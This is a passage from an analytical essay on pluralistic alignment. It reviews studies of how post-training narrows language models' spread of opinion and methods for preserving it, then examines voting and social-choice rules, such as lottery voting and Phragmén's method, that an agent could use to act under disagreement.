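For their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues put questions from GlobalOpinionQA to pretrained models and to alignment-trained versions of the same models. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and the public's answers in the United States, Japan and Germany. The table gives the results for the United States.

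| Model | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA, Alpaca version | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA, Tulu version | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distance between the American and Japanese publics was 0.26, so even before alignment every model was further from Americans than the Japanese are, and afterwards Gemma was twice as far. The aligned models also concentrated their probability on fewer answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that pretraining rewards a model for matching how often people write each answer, whereas alignment training doesn't.

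The two LLaMA rows start from the same model, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the training recipe. The GPT-3 row is less reliable because Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that the two versions were a before-and-after pair. The only exception to the pattern was on a personality questionnaire, where the later GPT-3 model was closer to people than the earlier one (0.44 against 0.60).

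These models are old, but the effect has persisted in newer ones. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the base model matched human behaviour better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. With successive generations of Qwen, the base models behaved more like people, but the gap between them and the instruction-tuned versions grew.

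### Fewer replies or fuller ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity is harmless. They had Llama 2 7B and its chat version answer 434 contested questions and 50 other open-ended ones in free text, five times each. On the contested questions, the vocabulary overlap between two replies to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long as the base model's.

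Lake and colleagues checked what the chat model had dropped by having GPT-4 rate how much of each base reply a chat reply covered and how helpful the base reply was. On the open-ended questions, base replies with content missing from the chat reply tended to be unhelpful, such as a stray block of data. The useful content mostly survived, and a single chat reply combined content from several base replies.

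GPT-4 also classified the replies to the contested questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent across its five replies to a question. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment reduces distributional pluralism and increases Overton pluralism.

Their findings are compatible with the 2024 measurements, because Sorensen and colleagues tested models on fixed answers, where a model can't choose "both". For example, a base model might oppose voting at 16 in half of its replies and support it in the other half, while its chat version always explains both sides. The chat version's replies no longer vary in opinion, but each one covers both views. When asked to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the chat version may still give the same letter every time.

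There are two reasons to discount the gain in coverage. GPT-4 is itself an aligned model and may rate replies like its own as more helpful. Some of the contested questions are also factual, including one about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and giving both sides of that question isn't obviously an improvement.

### Training on one side

Released models combine many kinds of training, which makes it hard to identify what narrows their spread of opinion. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a controlled experiment using questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on hard labels that always favoured the same side, with a separate run for each side of six values.

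The models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. They did this even on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. The models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. By the end of training, Llama-3.1 could follow instructions for both sides on almost none of the questions.

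A model might fail this test because it refuses or because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view. To separate these causes, Dierking and colleagues asked models which option expressed a given view. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the right option, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. Steering kept working for longer in free text, where some versions that no longer chose the letter of the opposing answer could still argue for that side.

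Dierking and colleagues repaired the damage by briefly training the final Llama-3.1 models to identify which answer matched each view. Steering success on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their one-sided default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

This lets a developer with a majority-position target keep a fixed default without losing steerable pluralism, as long as training includes the minority's view. Real majority labels would probably do less damage in the first place, because the same value wouldn't win every vote.

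### Training for the spread

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues tried to build a spread of answers into the training data from the start. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, choosing tasks with many valid outputs. Much of the data records how individual people answered surveys or rated texts. The rest includes poems in a set form and random draws from probability distributions.

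Each training example is a sequence that begins with a description of the task and continues with several questions and answers from the same source, often the same person. The loss counts only the answers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_j \log P_\theta(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j).$$

Here $z$ is the description, $x_j$ a question and $y_j$ its answer. When the model predicts the first answer, it has no information about the respondent, so the loss is lowest if its probabilities match the population's answers. If the first question is about the voting age, the model should give "no" a probability of 55%. If the question comes later, after the respondent has supported several other rights for teenagers, the model should move towards "yes". The same loss therefore trains both distribution matching and steering. In a fifth of the sequences, the training procedure leaves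 out the description and ignores the first answer, so that the model also learns to work from examples alone.

Sorensen and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on data sources not used in training. The table shows averages across the three models. The first two rows give results relative to the Spectrum-tuned models for predicting multiple-choice answers from earlier examples. The last two give the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts at tasks with many possible answers.

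| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (lower is better) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid outputs, from a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid outputs, from a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

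The instruction-tuned models picked the right answer about as often as the others, but their loss was more than twice as high because they were far too confident. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the instruction-tuned version was right 40.4% of the time and the Spectrum-tuned version 42.6%. The instruction-tuned version's confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 points on average, compared with less than 1 point for the Spectrum-tuned version. For the simulated assembly, Mazeika and colleagues used agreement with the majority as the score, which would have shown almost none of this difference.

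Spectrum Tuning matched distributions only modestly better than the pretrained models did. It did better in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's divergence was 0.094 before any tuning, 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning and 0.270 after ordinary instruction tuning. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the damage of ordinary instruction tuning. The remaining error is considerable. For a question that splits 55:45, a divergence of 0.077 would mean that the model gave the larger side about 85% to 89%.

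The divergences also make the pretrained models look better than they are, because Sorensen and colleagues calculated them after discarding any probability on text that wasn't a valid answer. Given only a description, pretrained models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% for Spectrum-tuned models. A developer who used a pretrained model to preserve the spread of opinion would often get no usable answer.

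Divergence depended on the training data as well as the loss. With 3,900 training sequences, the average divergence was 0.086 for data from the Spectrum collection and 0.111 for data that tested knowledge and skills. Starting from instruction-tuned models instead of pretrained ones gave the same divergence as the standard method, 0.069, so instruction tuning hadn't permanently removed the spread of opinion.

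Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as pretrained models on standard benchmarks, and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often fail to follow requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the best chat performance and a faithful spread of opinion may be fundamentally in tension, in which case developers would need separate models for the two.

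### Training directly on survey shares

A developer who cares only about public opinion can train a model on the share of people who chose each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and US opinion surveys. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Like the measure Suh and colleagues used, this distance accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale.

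Choosing one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17 without any retraining, so making the model less confident was enough to get more than half of the improvement. But changing the temperature can't change which answer the model ranks first, so it can't correct a model that has the public's preferences in the wrong order.

Jo trained separate models on topics such as religion, technology and politics, and nearly every one also matched the public better on the other topics. But the model trained on the main survey collection did slightly worse on most subjects in a general-knowledge test, possibly because it had learned to spread its probability over the answer letters. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on the same test but lost the ability to tell a joke, usually stopping after the set-up.

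### Adding a target to reward training

Chat models normally go through reward training, so a developer may prefer to protect the spread at that stage. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective, which grows as the mix of positions in the model's replies moves away from a mix the developer has chosen. Let $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ be the share of replies that would take position $s$ after ordinary reward training, and $t(s)$ the target share. They prove that the best model takes position $s$ with probability

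$$p(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, t(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the usual KL penalty and $\lambda$ the strength of the new one. Suppose ordinary training turns the voting-age split into 98:2 and the target is 55:45. If the penalties are equally strong, the result is about 89:11. If the new one is nine times as strong, it is 64:36. Within each position, the model still favours the same replies as before, so it can learn to argue well for either side.

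The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, has another language model rate the position of each reply. Estimating the mix of positions for each prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings from all prompts that involve the same value. A model could then meet a 55:45 target by always taking one side on 55% of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled mix the more natural target. Matching it would not preserve disagreement about the voting age, however, because the model could still answer "no" every time.

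In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved the model's positions on one value closer to the target while reward training pushed the model to one side of another value. The theory doesn't depend on pooling, so with more samples a developer could apply the penalty to each question separately.

### What a model states and what it produces

A model can also describe a split in opinion that its own answers don't follow. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open-weight models answer the World Values Survey as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. They compared the probabilities each model gave the answer letters with the percentages it wrote when asked for the whole distribution. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of the questions.

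| | Survey respondents | Stated percentages | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (0 = one answer, 1 = all equal) | 0.77 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.17–0.51 |
| Match with the survey (1 = perfect) | – | 0.84–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |

The stated percentages matched the survey better because their spread was closer to that of real opinion. They were no better overall at identifying the most popular answer. They were also a little too even, and a model can score well with even percentages without knowing much about opinion. Mongolia ranked second among the 66 for its match with one model's stated percentages when the prompt named no country. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being nearly evenly spread, rather than to the model's knowledge, because the model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

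*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that post-trained models are generally better than their base versions at estimating the distribution of opinion. In most tests, base models did at least as well as a guess that split opinion evenly across the answers, so some of this ability predates post-training. Together with the before-and-after comparisons, this suggests that alignment training narrows the range of answers a model gives without removing its ability to estimate how other people's opinions are distributed.

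When the goal is to tell users how the public divides, the percentages a model states are therefore usually a better estimate than its letter probabilities, unless the developer has trained those probabilities on survey shares.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{letters}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}.$$

Suppose a model states that 45% of citizens would say "yes" to votes at 16, but gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 90%. If the letter probability has a weight of $w = 0.2$ and the stated percentage has the rest, the average is 54% "yes". The split stays close, but "yes" now leads, matching the model's own top answer. Training sets the weight by rewarding averages near the stated percentages and penalising those with a different top answer from the model's own.

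Across six models and three survey collections, the average had the same top answer as the letter probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. But it was further from real opinion, with a total variation distance of 33.8 points compared with 28.8. Liu and colleagues judge this worthwhile because their overall score weights agreement and distance equally. The stated percentages are still better for estimating what the public thinks. The average is more useful for describing the model, but it doesn't change the model's answers, so users would still get "yes" nine times out of ten.

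### Keeping raters' disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, most directly compare ways to handle disagreement in preference training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies to prompts related to gender. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, and many were offensive. Among other things, raters scored on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a reply was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful, threatening or an attack on a group. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of them.

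Ali and colleagues prepared these ratings in five ways and used direct preference optimization to train seven small models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest point | −0.229 |
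| Take the most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting discards information in raters' disagreement.

The headline figure makes the comparison look clearer than it is, because keeping every rating also gave the developer about three times as many labels. Averaging gave one label per reply, the same as majority voting, and worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. But averaging also removes disagreement, since a reply that three raters score 3, 3 and 3 gets the same label as one they score 1, 3 and 5. The results therefore show that majority voting discarded useful information, but not that the model needed the disagreement in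 its training labels.

Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because three raters often have no majority on a five-point scale. If each picked one of the five points at random, all three would differ 48% of the time, and in those cases the label would be a randomly chosen rater's answer. That may be why majority voting barely beat using a single rater. On a yes-or-no question such as the voting age, three voters always produce a majority.

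The evaluation also has limits. Two experts checked the automatic scores on only 50 replies, with 85% agreement. The seven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all had their usual restrictions removed, so their toxicity could fall much further than an ordinary chat model's. The raters included relatively few conservatives and older people.

Some of the disagreement was about values. Men's odds of giving a reply a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. A developer who regards both groups' judgements as legitimate would be taking a side by treating the lower score as better.

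The experiment is only indirect evidence about political and moral opinion. All its methods share the goal of reducing toxicity, and a defender of the majority-position target could welcome richer ratings as a better way to achieve that. There is no such agreed goal for opinions on the voting age. Ali and colleagues also generated the models' replies at a temperature of zero, which gives one fixed reply per prompt, and scored toxicity rather than how well the replies matched the raters' distribution. A model could therefore get the best score in the table while giving every user the same side of a question on which opinion is split 55:45.

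## When the model must choose one action

A model can answer a question about the voting age by explaining both sides, but when it books a town hall or decides planning applications, it usually has to choose one action. With a majority-position target, it chooses the majority's option. With a distributional target, the developer still has to decide whether the model takes the most probable option or samples from its distribution. Overton pluralism doesn't select a single option, so the model would list the reasonable ones and leave the decision to a person. Under steerable pluralism, the model acts on the perspective it is given, and people must then settle who may supply that perspective.

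### From vote shares to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues trained their model on vote shares, but they describe a model's values as utilities. To get from choices to utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, the utility gap in standard deviations is

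$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A probability of 0.55 corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.13 standard deviations, a 4–2 vote to a gap of 0.43, and a 95:5 split to 1.64.

An agent that picks the option with the highest mean utility will choose "no" every time, however small the gap. It would also reject a lottery between the two options. If "yes" has a utility of 0 and "no" has 0.13, a lottery with a 55% chance of "no" has an expected utility of about 0.07, which is less than that of a certain "no". The agent would preserve the 55:45 split only if it drew a new utility for each option every time and picked the higher one.

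Real models do not always choose the option they rank highest. In the open-ended test, the assembly-trained model named its top-ranked option 30% of the time. The rate rose with capability, and the largest models named theirs more than 60% of the time. If that trend continues, soft labels will have less effect on which action a model takes.

A 55–45 split between "no" and "yes" may still affect what the model gives up to act on the majority's answer. A utility gap of 0.13 looks like near-indifference, so a side benefit worth 0.2 would be enough to switch the agent from "no" to "yes". But the 55% may be firmly opposed and the 45% firmly in favour. Mazeika and colleagues interpret an even split in a single model's answers as indifference, which is reasonable for one model, but a panel that splits 3–3 produces the same number even if none of its members is indifferent.

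If everyone has the same amount at stake, a utilitarian could partly defend the small gap, because "no" satisfies 55 people and disappoints 45, an average gain of only a tenth of each person's stake. But this defence fails when people agree about something trivial. Nearly everyone would rather receive $20 than $10, and if 99% of a panel voted that way, the gap would be 2.33 standard deviations, 18 times the gap for the voting age. Fitting all the comparisons together should shrink that gap somewhat, since both sums would lose to most other outcomes on the list. Even so, utilities fitted to a panel's votes partly measure how much people agree, and an agent that trades outcomes against one another needs to know how much those outcomes matter.

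### Three meanings of 55%

The number 0.55 can describe a population, one person's preference or a belief about the facts. Each calls for different behaviour from an agent.

| What 55% measures | What more evidence would do | What an agent could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| The share of citizens who favour "no" | Estimate the share more precisely | Apply a fair rule for settling disagreements |
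| How often one hesitant person would choose "no" | Confirm that the person is nearly indifferent | Take either option |
| Confidence that "no" is correct | Usually move the figure towards 0% or 100% | Investigate first, or choose an action it can undo |

An agent that mistakes the share of people who hold a view for confidence that the view is correct might keep researching a question on which people want different things. If it mistakes a 45% share for a weak preference, it will override 45% of the public for a small convenience. An agent could also mistake uncertainty about a fact, such as whether a bridge is safe, for a difference of opinion and act on each view in turn.

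In cross-entropy training, a target of 0.55 produces the same loss whether it came from 1,000 citizens, one person asked repeatedly, or an expert's estimate. A developer who wants the agent to treat these cases differently has to record where each target came from and give the agent that information when it acts.

### Drawing one ballot

If the 55% is a share of people, the agent could choose at random in proportion to support. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed electing legislators this way. Voters in each district would cast ballots as usual, and officials would draw one at random to decide the winner. Across 100 districts that each split 55:45, the smaller party would win about 45 seats instead of none. Candidates would also have a reason to seek every vote, since raising their support from 51% to 90% would greatly improve their chances.

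Amar rejected using the method to choose a governor, because one person can't be a cross-section of the public. If 2% of voters back eccentrics, a 50-member assembly would have about one eccentric, who could do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. An agent making a single important decision is more like the governor than the assembly.

Amar also opposed drawing lots on individual bills, because the losers could resubmit their proposal the next day. Users of a language model can resubmit a request in seconds. If a model approves a request with probability 0.45 and makes a new draw each time, someone who asks five times has a 95% chance of at least one approval. To prevent this, the developer would have to make one draw per decision and save the result.

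Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends lottery voting for decisions as well as elections. Everyone has the same chance of casting the deciding vote, so the method treats voters equally even though the majority sometimes loses. It also gives a permanent minority a real chance of winning each vote. Saunders recommends it only when the groups' interests conflict, no option is terrible, the question isn't purely factual, and a persistent minority would otherwise always lose. Where majorities change from one issue to the next, he thinks majority rule may well be better because it satisfies more people.

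Separate draws can also produce conflicting decisions. An agent preparing an election might draw "yes" on Monday and print registration forms for 16-year-olds, then draw "no" on Tuesday and reject the forms. Saunders suggests putting decisions that depend on each other to a single vote. For an agent, that means drawing once for the whole plan instead of at each step.

#### Honest votes and lost compromises

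Lottery voting gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the result. Majority rule also gives them no reason to lie when there are two options. For three or more, Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use rankings, never reward lying and never select an option that everyone ranks below some other option. He proved that every such rule works by choosing one voter, possibly at random, and selecting that voter's favourite. Lottery voting is the only one of these rules that gives all voters equal influence.

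Gibbard called methods like lottery voting "grossly defective" because they ignore every ballot except one. Suppose citizens can also lower the voting age for local elections only, and both sides rank this second. Each citizen values their first choice at 1, the local option at 0.8 and their last choice at 0. A lottery between first choices is worth 0.55 to "no" supporters and 0.45 to "yes" supporters. Everyone would be better off with the local option, but lottery voting never selects it. Gibbard also proved that the only way to rule out this kind of loss while keeping votes honest is to make one person a permanent dictator.

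#### Rare and terrible draws

An option with 1% support would win about 100 of 10,000 draws. If one of those actions is catastrophic, the other 9,900 don't make up for it. Saunders replies that courts can remove options that violate rights, and that a rule can exclude any option with less than, say, 10% support. The first safeguard matters more, since a 10% threshold wouldn't exclude a harmful option that 15% of people want. Both safeguards abandon strict proportionality, as a developer does by removing dangerous answers from a distributional target.

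The prospect of a random draw can give extremists power even if the draw is hypothetical. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, examines a proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want on reflection. Delegates representing every person negotiate as though a random draw will settle the vote, although no draw takes place. If 1% of people were fanatics who wanted everyone else to suffer as much as possible, the others would negotiate as though they faced a 1% chance of the worst punishment. If that punishment would reduce each person's well-being by 2,000 units, the expected loss would be 20. They would therefore agree to a guaranteed punishment that reduced it by 10, and the fanatics would accept if they preferred that to a 1% chance of the worst.

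The result depends on how terrible the fanatics' threat is, so a group much smaller than 1% could produce the same result with a worse threat. Removing the assumption of a random draw isn't a complete solution, because Cederborg notes that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposes counting a preference about a person only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This would remove the fanatics' threat, but someone still has to decide which preferences are "about" a person. For example, a preference about whether 16-year-olds may vote is about them, but also about everyone the elected government will govern.

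### Taking turns

Random draws are proportional only on average. Over ten decisions, a 45% minority has about a 10% chance of winning two or fewer. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) describes rules that make a series of decisions proportional without relying on chance. In each round, voters mark all the options they approve of, and the rule selects one. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which they approved of the selected option.

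One such rule comes from a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for parliamentary elections. Suppose an agent books a town hall for one event each week, and 55 residents always want sport while 45 always want concerts. Each booking adds 100 points to the running total of the group that wanted it. The agent picks the option whose group would then have the lowest total per person.

| Week | Total paid per sport supporter if sport wins | Total paid per concert supporter if concerts win | Booking |
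|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 2.22 | Sport |
| 2 | 3.64 | 2.22 | Concert |
| 3 | 3.64 | 4.44 | Sport |
| 4 | 5.45 | 4.44 | Concert |
| 5 | 5.45 | 6.67 | Sport |

After ten weeks, sport has six bookings and concerts have four. After twenty weeks, sport has 11 and concerts have 9, exactly 55% and 45%. Average satisfaction is the same as for random draws, but the concert supporters know they will get their share.

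The rule also selects compromises. Suppose that in week 2 someone proposes a dance competition that all 100 residents approve of. The cost would fall mainly on the concert supporters, who haven't paid yet, and bring everyone's total to 2.00. That is lower than the 2.22 for a concert, so the agent books the competition.

Peters reports that the method guarantees a proportional share of decisions to groups whose members agree. For example, if 30% of voters approve of at least one common option in every round, the decisions will satisfy that group in at least 30% of rounds. Saunders considered turn-taking impractical, partly because groups change from one issue to another. Phragmén's rule avoids that problem by keeping an account for each voter instead of each group. It doesn't address his other concern, that people would manipulate the agenda to get their turn when something important comes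 up. Voters can also cheat by withholding approval from an option they expect to win anyway, which saves their tokens for a later round.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this rule and two others on the Moral Machine data, a large collection of people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They trained preference models on answers from different countries and had the models vote. Satisfaction was more equal across demographic groups than when a single global model made the decisions. The two other rules meet stricter standards of proportionality, but one works only when all the decisions are known in advance, which is rarely the case for an agent. Because all the voters were models standing in for people, the experiment tests how the rules combine votes but not how accurate those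 votes are.

Peters also suggests using proportional rules in RLHF. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, majority rule on each prompt produces training data that always discourage emojis. A proportional rule would favour emojis on about 40% of prompts. Developers would need to know which rater gave each answer so that they could keep an account for each person. Peters warns that the proportionality might go "missing" in later steps. I think that's likely with ordinary reward training. Unless something in the prompts distinguishes that 40% from the rest, the reward model will learn a 60:40 preference against emojis, and reward maximization will remove them almost everywhere.

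For agents that take high-stakes actions, Peters imagines several models that each follow a different ethical framework and vote on what to do. Each vote would depend on what the agent had already done. A model that lost the first few rounds might start voting with the majority just to keep the plan consistent, and its framework would then have less influence than its weight implies.

Proportional rules have two limits that matter for an agent. They count decisions without weighing their importance, so the concert supporters could win nine quiet weeks in winter while sport gets all the summer holidays. They also need a series of decisions to share out. The town hall can alternate between sport and concerts, but a country can't sensibly change its voting age every year.

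### Finding an option both sides accept

When a decision comes up only once, an agent can look for an option that wasn't on the ballot. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that writes a statement of common ground for a small group of people who disagree. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it works as follows:

1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.
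2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a ranked voting method and shows the group the top statements.
5. The group ranks them and criticizes the winner, and the system repeats the process with the criticisms added.

Participants endorsed these statements more than ones written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided after the process. The predicted vote contributed most to the quality of the statements. This is also a simulated election, but unlike in the simulated citizen assembly, the predictions start from what real participants wrote, and the same participants then judge the result.

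The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size. After the round of criticism, the revised statements gave minority views more than their share. Someone who wants a distributional target would call this an error, but it looks better to someone worried about a minority that always loses. The extra weight may also help explain why the groups came closer together, though the results don't establish that.

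Compromise comes from the candidate statements, since the ranked voting method doesn't itself favour minorities. A statement that makes a concession to the minority can beat one that makes none if most of the majority doesn't mind the concession. An agent could apply the same procedure to actions by generating many options and predicting how each person affected would rank them. But people can agree on a vague sentence more easily than on a budget or a date, so high endorsement of statements is only weak evidence that the procedure would find acceptable actions. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, whose views would then count for less.

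Some disputes have no good middle option. Saunders points out that each side may prefer a chance of getting everything it wants over a compromise that satisfies nobody. If the local-elections option were worth only 0.3 to each side, the 55:45 lottery would be better for both.

### Asking the people affected

An agent can also give more weight to the people who will live with the result. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that can write stories copied from copyrighted work. Most users might say they would enjoy the stories, but a developer could give copyright holders a veto. For judgments about harm, the developer could choose raters from the groups most exposed to it, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. One justification is fairness, and another is accuracy, because people who experience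 a harm often know more about it.

A veto for those most affected works best when an action mainly concerns one identifiable person. An agent can ask someone before sending an email in their name, without polling anyone else. In a decision about the voting age, 16- and 17-year-olds have the most obvious stake, but a veto would let them settle the matter before anyone else was heard. Vetoes also favour inaction. If supporters and opponents of lowering the voting age each hold one, the agent can do nothing and the age stays at 18, as the opponents wanted.

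### A role instead of a vote

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use these cases in a broader argument that people's combined preferences are the wrong target for AI. The best-known argument on the other side is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI follow the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

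$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

With equal weights and equal stakes, this agent always chooses "no" on a 55:45 question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's preferences often don't form a single consistent scale, and that comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral judgment that can't be derived from the mathematics. They also doubt that any company or government able to build an AI that serves everyone impartially would have an incentive to do so.

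"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's values and autonomy, admit when it is unsure what the user wants, and refuse to harm others. The paper argues that much of RLHF already works this way, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless instead of saying what they personally want. On this view, votes are evidence about what matters to people, and the developer still has to decide how the system should act on it.

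The argument is convincing for roles with clear rules. If a model is used in an electoral registration office and the law sets the voting age at 18, it should reject every application to vote at 16. Sampling from a distributional target would register 45% of the applicants illegally. A majority-position target would give the right result only as long as most of the public agreed with the law.

Appealing to shared standards is less helpful when people disagree about the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. They suggest that each group could run its own system where the effects on outsiders are small, and that developers of systems with larger effects could use the rules people would accept after a hypothetical bargain. Someone would have to predict that bargain, and Jang and colleagues' simulated panels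 reached the opposite verdict to a real deliberation, whichever of the six models was used. If developers hold a real negotiation instead, it could end with 55% in favour of one rule and 45% in favour of another, and they would still need a way to choose.
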